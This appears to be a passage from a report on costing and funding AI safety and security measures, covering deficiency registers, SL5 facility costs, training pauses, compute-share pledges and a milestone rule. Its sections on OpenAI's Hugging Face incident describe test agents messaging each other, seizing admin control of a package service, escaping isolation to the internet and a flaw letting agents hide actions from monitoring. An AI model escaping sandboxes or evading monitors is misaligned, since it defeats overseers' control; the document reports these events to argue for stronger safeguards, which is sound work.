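Preparing now is cheaper because the 40 percent chance of needing the protection is above the break-even point of 100/350, or about 29 percent. If the developer decides to prepare, its estimate has to include the full $100 million. Weighting that cost by the 40 percent chance would give $40 million, which is not enough to prepare. Weighting by probability is suitable only for safeguards that the developer can delay buying until tests show that it needs them.

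### The price of the top level

There doesn't seem to be a sound public estimate of what SL5 would cost. Nevo wrote that full-scale SL5 facilities would require "tens of billions in funding", but didn't specify their size or break down the figure.

Much of that sum could be the cost of an ordinary data centre. Epoch AI estimates that a large one costs $8.5 million a year to own and run for each megawatt of computing equipment. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site without special protection would cost $8.5 billion a year, or $34 billion over four years. A developer already planning to build the site needs to know how much more the secure version would cost, which can't be worked out from Nevo's figure.

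The cost also depends on whether the facility will train models or only run them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that engineers could build SL5 sites today with proven technology, but its design is only for running trained models, with fixed software, few connections and little physical access. This narrower scope may explain the apparent conflict with the draft standard's warning about chips. Training a new model requires constant software changes and moving a great deal of data. A developer might therefore reach SL5 for protecting a finished model years before it could do so for training one, and should price the two separately. RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes next, which would also give estimators something to price.

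Expert rankings of cost-effectiveness can't replace cost estimates. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations. It ranks a shared library of security resources, specifications for testing defences with simulated attacks, and incident response plans as the most cost-effective measures. It places tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights among the ten most important. These rankings may help a developer decide what to do first, but they don't include a price for any measure. Some contributors disclosed that they work for security companies that could gain business from the recommendations.

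Some of the money may have to come from governments. Nevo argued that companies spend too little on security because other people would suffer much of the harm from a theft, and because a company that spends heavily while its competitors don't falls behind. He wanted the government to own the most secure facilities. Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. A developer that expects the government to pay should still list the full cost.

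A developer that has promised SL5 should list it as unpriced until somebody publishes a proper estimate of its cost. It can still price a feasibility study, a design, and fixes for any weaknesses it has already found at lower security levels.

### Federal lists of security weaknesses

US federal agencies already keep a plan of action and milestones for their computer systems, which is similar to a deficiency register. It lists the tasks needed to correct known weaknesses, the resources each task requires, and the target dates for its milestones. The requirement to keep one appears in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls. The draft SL5 standard builds on the same catalogue, so a developer that adopted the standard in full would probably have to keep such a plan too.

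A plan with a column for resources can still be of little use for budgeting. Staff can leave the column blank, enter a token sum, or write that existing employees will do the work without checking that they have time. Even a good estimate may not be funded.

Missing prices make the total hard to estimate. Suppose a plan lists 50 weaknesses, and the 30 with prices would cost $12 million to correct, an average of $400,000 each. If the other 20 cost the same on average, the total is $20 million. But staff probably price the simple repairs first, so the other 20 could cost much more.

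A weakness may go uncorrected even after it has been listed. In a 2018 review of the cybersecurity of US weapon systems, GAO described a programme that had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment. Testers used the same weaknesses to take control of the system again. Officials said they had identified a solution but hadn't put it in place, and blamed contractor error.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face break-in

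OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the problem to Artifactory, a program that gave agents in isolated test environments access to software packages. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents in Artifactory, and agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation but decided they didn't need to stop the test.

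On 5 July, after Artifactory stopped working, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, removed a shared credential, blocked the routes the agents had used and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The next day, the agents got back on the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw. The incident managers hadn't understood the significance of the agents' messages.

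Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepted that some of them could have led to an earlier response. According to The Stack, the Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to such an incident.

This case shows why the wording of a register matters. If OpenAI had listed the first flaw in Artifactory as the deficiency, it could have closed the entry on 6 July, after blocking that route. If it had recorded that agents could get out of a supposedly isolated environment, the entry would have stayed open until somebody had looked for other routes. The two entries would also have led to different cost estimates, because blocking the first route took about two days, while securing the whole environment took weeks and interrupted training.

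This is easier to see now than it was in May. The early sightings came from different research projects, and OpenAI has no evidence that some of the May activity was connected to the later break-in. An estimator in June might reasonably have entered a wide range, from the cost of a small software change to that of a rebuilt test environment, but zero would have been hard to defend once a team had seen agents using the internet without permission.

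### What OpenAI upgraded

After the break-in, OpenAI began requiring high-risk code written by its models to run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so that one failure doesn't let an agent escape. It also started to restrict or replace shared services such as Artifactory, add sensors, and build a way to shut down evaluations quickly across the company.

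Some of these costs are mostly one-off, such as moving existing work to the new environments. Others, such as simulated attacks and reviewing new security logs, will recur every year. OpenAI said the work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure.

Testing the repairs also showed that more were needed. In September, after another model gained limited internet access, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services.

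One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Its developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they hadn't released a new version. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reported that METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this. A register should mark such repairs as complete but unverified and include the cost of checking them.

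### How long OpenAI paused training

OpenAI paused different work for different periods. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The table draws on two of OpenAI's announcements and the later press reports.

| Work | Length of pause |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Varied, because OpenAI cleared each type of work separately |
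| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | At least ten days, ending on 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models, after the September incident | 11 days, ending on 1 October |

The July incident also affected products. Fortune (2026) reported that the release of Astra slipped by some weeks because of the pause.

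Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a cost from these periods. Adding them together would count some days more than once, and many computers presumably continued with other work, since OpenAI ran smaller training jobs while its largest was on hold.

Even the dates used in an estimate need checking. Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dated the September incident to the 2nd, but counting back 11 days from 1 October gives the 20th. If idle computers cost $3 million a day, starting the pause on 2 September instead of the 20th would overstate its cost by $54 million.

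### Anthropic's engineers and delayed training

In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. At an assumed $300,000 each, their time would cost $45 million a year. The transfer may not have increased the company's payroll, so an estimate of new spending alone might have left it out. But the engineers' previous work had to wait or go to somebody else, so the estimate should include their time at full cost, although only part of it would count as security.

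Anthropic put off training a new model for more than a month so that the model could be better protected against theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes a delay to pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, despite the word "halts" in its headline. The difference affects the cost because delaying the start gives managers time to find other work for the computers, while stopping a run midway can leave them idle at short notice.

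Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing whether it uses it or not. According to figures in The Indian Express, it has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $269 billion, with some exceptions in the contracts. A pause therefore saves it little of this money. When a model is delayed, Anthropic loses whatever else the computers could have produced, plus any revenue it misses by releasing the model late. It warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

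### Whether delay belongs in the estimate

Suppose a developer has three known security gaps and has to stop training for 14 days to close them. Its idle computers cost $3 million a day during that time.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Replace a shared service that lets test agents reach the internet | $15 million |
| Move the model's weights to more secure storage | $25 million |
| Add sensors and security logs | $8 million |
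| Subtotal for the repairs | $48 million |
| Idle computers, 14 days × $3 million | $42 million |
| Total | $90 million |

The figure of $3 million a day is invented but realistic. At Epoch AI's price, it pays for about 130 megawatts of computing, roughly an eighth of a one-gigawatt data centre. The same amount is about 6 percent of Anthropic's daily spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

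The main reason to include the delay is that leaving it out can make the more expensive repair look cheaper. Suppose the engineers could build the new systems alongside the old ones for $60 million and stop training for only three days. The original plan is $12 million cheaper on repair costs alone, but when the cost of idle computers is included, it comes to $90 million and the alternative to $69 million.

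Whether the $42 million is an additional cost depends on the schedule. The strongest objection to including it is that the developer would have paid for the computers anyway. If the training run had two spare weeks before the developer needed the computers for something else, the pause may add nothing. If the run now occupies them for 14 days longer, the developer must rent more computing or put off other work, and the $42 million belongs in the estimate. If the training budget already includes the extra two weeks, a separate line for idle computers would count them twice.

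The cost also falls if the computers can do other useful work. If two-thirds of them could serve customers or run other experiments of equal value, idle time would cost $14 million under the original plan and $3 million under the alternative. The original plan would then cost $62 million and the alternative $63 million. The better choice therefore depends on how easily the developer can reassign its computers, which its engineers should be able to work out before the pause.

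Lost sales belong on a separate line, as they do when a model fails a test. If the 14-day pause delays a release that would have brought in an extra $2 million a day, the developer might lose $28 million, or much less if testing would have delayed the release anyway. Managers could exaggerate lost sales to argue against stopping, and keeping lost sales out of the $90 million makes that argument easier to check.

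The developer may be able to avoid much of the idle time by repairing known gaps earlier. If it closed the same three gaps during a planned ten-day break between training runs, only four of the 14 days would add idle time. That idle time would cost $12 million, bringing the total to $60 million. The $30 million difference is a cost of waiting until an incident forces the developer to stop.

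## Setting the total budget and checking it

The invented examples in the last three sections can be combined into one budget for a developer that releases a new model and runs it for a year.

| Item | Full budget | Without the storage fix |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, including an allowance for a failed round | $5.8 million | $5.8 million |
| Monitoring for a year | $10.8 million | $10.8 million |
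| Security repairs and idle computers | $90.0 million | $65.0 million |
| Total | $106.6 million | $81.6 million |
| Share of a $2 billion programme | 5.3 percent | 4.1 percent |

The right-hand column leaves out the $25 million for moving the model's weights to more secure storage. A reader who saw only the 4.1 percent would have no reason to suspect the omission.

The share can rise even when the budget leaves out the storage fix. If the developer switched to a monitor that adds 20 percent to computing costs, as OpenAI's does, monitoring would cost $54 million a year. The budget without the storage fix would then be $124.8 million, or 6.2 percent of the programme, compared with 5.3 percent for the complete budget, but the weights would still be in the less secure storage.

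A developer can set its total budget by promising a fixed share of spending, adding up the costs of the items in a deficiency register, or adding a reserve based on past overruns.

### A fixed share of spending

In July 2023 OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to research on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, and set up a team called Superalignment to do it. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to that amount. Six people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when it had about 25 members left. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions, but Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote publicly that it had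 sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The wording made the pledge hard to check. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the total in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little by May 2024 and still claimed to be on schedule. The company has since said that it promised the computing to AI safety, not to that team.

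The pledge also covered only the computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing doubled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be 1.25 percent of its total four years later.

A larger proposal appeared in *Science* in May 2024. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They described this share as comparable to what companies and funders spend on making AI more capable. They cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety, and argued that developers can't solve the open problems just by training bigger models. Their argument is about priorities and doesn't depend on the cost of any particular fix.

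Newer proposals would put a share into law. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggested requiring US developers to use at least 25 percent of their computing for safety research and 70 percent for serving customers, leaving only 5 percent for making models more capable. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent and rise if it seemed to be working. By contrast, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, would encourage developers to move resources to safety or to wider use of existing models, but only after automated AI research had crossed a risk threshold.

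These percentages apply to different totals. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing, half of it on research and development, and has no other research costs.

| Pledge, proposal or measurement | Share | Of what | Amount a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's proposed minimum | 25 percent | All computing | $2.5 billion |
| Bengio and colleagues' proposal | At least a third | AI research budget | At least $1.7 billion |
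| Anthropic's figure for one week of July 2026 | 6 percent | Computing for AI research | $0.3 billion |
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | 20 percent over four years | Computing secured by July 2023 | Unknown without the 2023 amount |

The share of a company's computing that goes to safety in a single week can vary with which computing is counted. In the week when safety took 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing, it took 12 percent of the computing for AI-driven research, according to The Indian Express.

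The case for a fixed share depends on the assumptions that developers would otherwise spend too little, that much of the necessary work isn't on any list yet, and that outsiders can check a percentage more easily than a list of repairs. The first two are plausible, because companies don't bear all the harm from an accident and a deficiency register can't include research into problems nobody has found.

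The third assumption is weaker, because somebody has to decide what counts as safety. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so a company could label ordinary product work as safety research. The AI Futures Project would address this by requiring developers to publish the code and results from their safety computing, with limited exceptions. A company that used this computing to improve its products would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. The group acknowledges that researchers might then avoid using the company's secret production code, which could make their experiments less relevant. Many repairs are also unsuited to publication. For example, no company should have to publish how it protects its weights.

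A fixed share also grows with spending, whether or not the need for safety work grows at the same rate. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure almost quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. A fixed share of that spending would have almost quadrupled too. This might be more money than the available researchers could spend well, or too little if the new models were far more dangerous.

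*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) offers some support for committing to a share in advance. Gan, an economist, modelled a developer that divides its computing between capability research, safety research and customers over an 18-month period of rapid progress. He compared the best constant shares the developer could choose without knowing how productive safety research would be with the best shares it could choose if it knew. If safety research doesn't also make models more capable, committing in advance adds no more than 0.28 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. If safety research might also make models more capable, the increase can reach 5.9 points in the main case. The difficulty of separating safety from capability research therefore affects both how well a fixed share works and how easily outsiders can check it.

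Timing also matters in the model. At a normal pace, with 5 percent of computing for safety, Gan assumes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Raising the safety share to a constant 14.8 percent, by taking computing from customers, reduces the probability to 57.7 percent. Using more of the safety computing early, with the same total loss of service to customers, reduces it to 51.0 percent. The constant share therefore achieves about 72 percent of the possible reduction. These figures depend on assumed risks, so they are useful for comparing policies but not as forecasts.

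### An itemised estimate

An estimate built from a deficiency register links every dollar to a piece of work. In the combined example, the register would have an entry for weight storage. If nobody had priced the fix, the auditor would see a blank next to that entry.

This approach relies on the developer having found its important faults and recorded them honestly, and on estimators being able to price each repair or say that they can't. The first condition is harder to meet. A developer that tests thoroughly might list $48 million of security repairs, while a careless competitor with the same weaknesses lists $10 million. The careless developer would have the smaller budget and might appear safer.

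Developers could start a register with gaps they have already admitted. The Future of Life Institute surveyed companies on how much of their safety frameworks they had put into practice. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, but three other developers' answers implied that some work remained. The institute asked companies with substantially implemented frameworks which elements were missing and when those elements would be ready, but not what the remaining work would cost.

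A register also can't set the budget for open-ended research. If a developer promised 20 percent of a $2 billion programme for safety, it would have $400 million to spend, nearly four times the cost of everything in the combined example. The remaining $293 million might be well spent on research, but the register couldn't show whether it was.

A share that is slightly too low creates a different problem. If the same developer promised 5 percent, it would have $100 million, which is $6.6 million short. Managers could stay within the limit by dropping the $8 million for sensors and security logs, and still say the company had kept its promise. A developer should therefore treat the cost of the register as a minimum and add any research budget to it.

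### A reserve based on past overruns

Reference class forecasting estimates the cost of a project from the outcomes of similar projects. It grew out of Kahneman and Tversky's work on the planning fallacy, and Flyvbjerg helped turn it into a method for transport projects. The forecaster chooses a group of comparable finished projects and calculates how far each one exceeded its original estimate. The forecaster then decides how much risk of an overrun is acceptable and adds the corresponding percentage to the new estimate.

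Suppose a developer's last ten safety budgets overran by 0, 0, 5, 10, 20, 25, 30, 40, 60 and 90 percent. The average is 28 percent. If the developer wanted enough money in eight cases out of ten, it would add 40 percent to its next budget, because eight of the overruns were no larger than that.

In the combined example, the budget without the storage fix is $81.6 million. Adding the average overrun gives:

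Budget with reserve = 81.6 × 1.28 = $104.4 million

This is only 2 percent below the full cost of $106.6 million, even though the forecaster knew nothing about the storage. The method can correct the total because earlier programmes also left out repairs that they later had to pay for, and their overruns include that cost. A conventional management reserve of 5 to 10 percent would have added at most $8.2 million.

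Even if the total is nearly correct, the secure storage for the weights may not get built, because the $22.8 million reserve has no task, owner or date attached to it. If the model fails an evaluation or a supplier raises its prices, managers will spend the reserve on those problems. They may then discover the storage problem after the money has gone, or too late to build anything before training starts.

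Reference class forecasting assumes that the earlier programmes were similar to the new one and that their records show what the work cost. The second assumption often fails for safety repairs, because a programme that never repairs a fault has no overrun to record. NASA's return-to-flight work, for example, finished under budget but did not fully meet three safety recommendations. A forecaster who used that project as a guide would have reduced the next budget. An AI developer that replaced each model before repairing it could create a similarly misleading record.

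There are also too few comparable AI programmes. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues studied 258 transport projects, while a developer may release only a few major models a year, under requirements that keep changing. Using transport overruns would give a larger sample, but there is little reason to expect a railway and an AI model to go over budget from the same causes.

If the register is already complete, a reserve based on past omissions may be too large. Adding 28 percent to $106.6 million gives $136.4 million, some of which would cover mistakes the developer no longer makes. The developer can reduce this error by recording how much of each past overrun came from missing work and how much from underpriced work, then lowering the allowance for missing work as its lists improve.

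It is probably best to budget for known repairs from a register and keep a reserve for what the register misses. A fixed share of the budget is more useful for research, where there is no list to add up. The reserve should never be the only money available for a fault already recorded.

### A rule for training and release

A complete budget doesn't ensure that anybody pays for the repairs before they are needed. A developer could test a rule that no model passes a training or release milestone until every blocking deficiency has a fix, a price, agreed funding and a date, or until a named person has accepted the risk in writing. A blocking deficiency is a failure to meet a condition that the developer's safety framework sets for that milestone. The date can be no later than the day the safeguard must work.

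The table applies the rule to four invented deficiencies, for a developer about to start a training run.

| Deficiency | Fix and price | Funding | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test agents can reach the internet through a shared service | Replace the service; $15 million | Security budget, agreed | Before training | Training can start |
| Storage for the weights is below the promised security level | More secure storage; $25 million | None | None | Blocks training |
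| Too few sensors to detect a break-in | Sensors and logs; $8 million | Security budget, agreed | Two months after training starts | Blocks training, unless somebody accepts the risk for two months |
| No reliable test of whether the model behaves differently when tested; framework requires one before release | No known fix; unpriced | Research budget | None | Doesn't block training, but blocks release unless somebody accepts the risk |

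Under the rule, the storage entry shows no funding or date, so the problem is visible even though the total budget looks normal. The rule also gives managers a reason to act early, because idle computers cost $3 million a day and nine days of waiting would cost $27 million, more than the storage itself.

Nobody seems to have tested a rule like this on AI models, but some of the engineering cases suggest how it might work. At Hanford, where the hydrogen problem still hadn't been fully priced after ten years, the rule would have stopped work on the affected buildings or required an official to sign off on continuing. Before the shuttle flew in 2005, somebody would have had to sign off on flying even though NASA hadn't fully met three recommendations. The rule wouldn't have caught the foam ramp problem, because NASA believed it had already solved it.

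The result can also depend on how staff describe a fault. If the rule had applied to OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, an entry covering only the agents' first route to the internet would have let the evaluations resume. An entry covering the whole test environment would have required a broader fix or a signature.

A developer could try the rule for a year without letting it block any milestones. Staff would record which milestones it would have blocked, how long the missing prices and funding took to arrive, and whether the same faults later caused incidents. Including training runs and internal releases would give more cases than public releases alone. A year might be too short to show that the rule prevents accidents, but the trial could show whether it mostly finds real gaps or mostly produces paperwork.

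### Gaming, secrecy and competition

Managers can technically comply with the rule by entering a token price, setting a date they don't expect to meet, or describing a fault too narrowly. An independent estimate of the most expensive repairs would make token prices harder to defend. Auditors can also compare past entries with what the developer later spent, but neither check helps if people stop recording faults.

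The easiest way to get round the rule is to sign an acceptance for every deficiency. If a developer has 40 blocking deficiencies and signs for 35 of them, the rule has changed very little. Each acceptance should therefore give a reason and an expiry date, and it shouldn't be signed by anyone whose pay depends on the release. Finding the right person may be difficult. The Future of Life Institute concluded that developers' frameworks sometimes lack both clear decision authority and genuinely independent audits.

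Small developers could find the rule expensive. The $5.8 million evaluation is about 0.3 percent of a $2 billion programme but nearly 12 percent of a $50 million one. The rule should therefore depend on what a model can do. A small company whose model crosses no threshold for dangerous capabilities would have few blocking deficiencies, while one with a very dangerous model would have to meet the same conditions as a large company. Small companies could share tests to reduce the cost. The AI Futures Project would let a company donate computing to outside safety organisations instead of running its own research projects.

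Developers that let anyone download their models may expect customers to pay for some safeguards. After the French company Mistral received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, it replied that its customers decide how to use its models and can build in the safety controls they need, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. This may suit customers with good security teams, but the cost of any necessary safeguard still belongs in a full estimate, with a note of who has agreed to pay. Thousands of customers are unlikely to have agreed to pay for it, and some may not know that the safeguard is missing.

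A published register would help attackers by showing them which weaknesses a developer hasn't repaired. Developers could instead publish the number of blocking deficiencies, the total cost of the repairs, the share with agreed funding and the number of signed acceptances. Auditors would see the full list. Once a weakness is repaired, developers could publish its entry so that outsiders could compare the original price with the final cost.

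Competition is a stronger objection because a developer that stops to fund a repair may lose customers to one that doesn't. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option to slow or pause development. They would use it only if several well-resourced companies in different countries stopped at the same time, on identical terms that others could verify. The milestone rule requires less, because a developer can avoid delay by funding repairs in advance and can still go ahead by openly accepting a risk.

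How far a developer falls behind depends partly on where it gets the resources. In Gan's model, taking computing from customers doesn't slow research. Halving the computing for capability research delays the end of the 18-month period by 4.1 months, partly because the total supply of computing keeps growing. Gan calculates that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. For a developer in that position, his model suggests that slowing capability research would harm customers less than cutting their service. But slowing research also gives competitors time to catch up, and the model treats the competitor as a fixed deadline rather than a company that might respond.

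A requirement on all developers would reduce this problem. The four companies that weakened their pledges to pause had made them voluntarily, and Axios suggested that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable alternative. Axios also pointed out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason for caution about the grades, but readers can check how the pledges changed by comparing the old and new policies.

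### Who could check the budget

Evaluators who work inside a developer can probably check a safety budget best, because they can talk to engineers, see how the company uses its computers and ask why a fault has no funding. The AI Futures Project wants auditors to have access like that of privileged employees so they can verify how much computing goes to safety. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to accept embedded evaluators even if other developers do not, but wants other measures to slow AI development to apply across the industry.

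An evaluator hired to test models may not have the authority or the skills to check a budget. Checking the combined example would require access to the register, the list of funded projects and several departments' accounts, as well as someone who can price a repair. An evaluation team could include a cost analyst, as NASA did when it reviewed requests for shuttle money.

A safety case could also make the budget part of a release review. Bengio and colleagues want developers to have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, and governments to employ experts and outside auditors to assess the evidence. OpenAI has started to ask for safety cases, though its own staff can review them unless it invites someone else. If a safety case relies on people reading 50,000 alerts a month but the developer has funded only enough reviewers for 25,000, the argument fails because half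 the alerts will go unread. A reviewer will find this only by asking how the company will pay for each safeguard and for how long.

The AI Futures Project would go further by having outside assessors estimate each company's risk and setting a legal limit on the total. It thinks this would work better than a fixed share of computing if the assessors were competent, because a company would gain from withdrawing a misbehaving model or choosing a safer but more expensive design. It also warns that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a limit on near-term risk might encourage too little long-term research. An assessor could use the register as evidence, since a company that hasn't funded its repairs will probably remain riskier than it claims.

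Existing rules deal more with frameworks than with budgets. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. California's law requires large developers to have a framework that covers how they assess dangerous capabilities, according to METR. These rules give an auditor conditions to compare with a model's test results, which is the first step in building a register. But a developer could comply with both provisions without showing what its unfinished safeguards will cost.

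The EU code comes closest to covering budgets, because it calls for a company's management to make sure that the people responsible for controlling serious risks have appropriate staff, money and computing power. A regulator could use this to ask why a known repair has no funding. But the code doesn't specify how much is appropriate, and a company could reasonably point to a large safety department as evidence that it complies. The regulator would need the register to find out whether that department has the $25 million for the storage.
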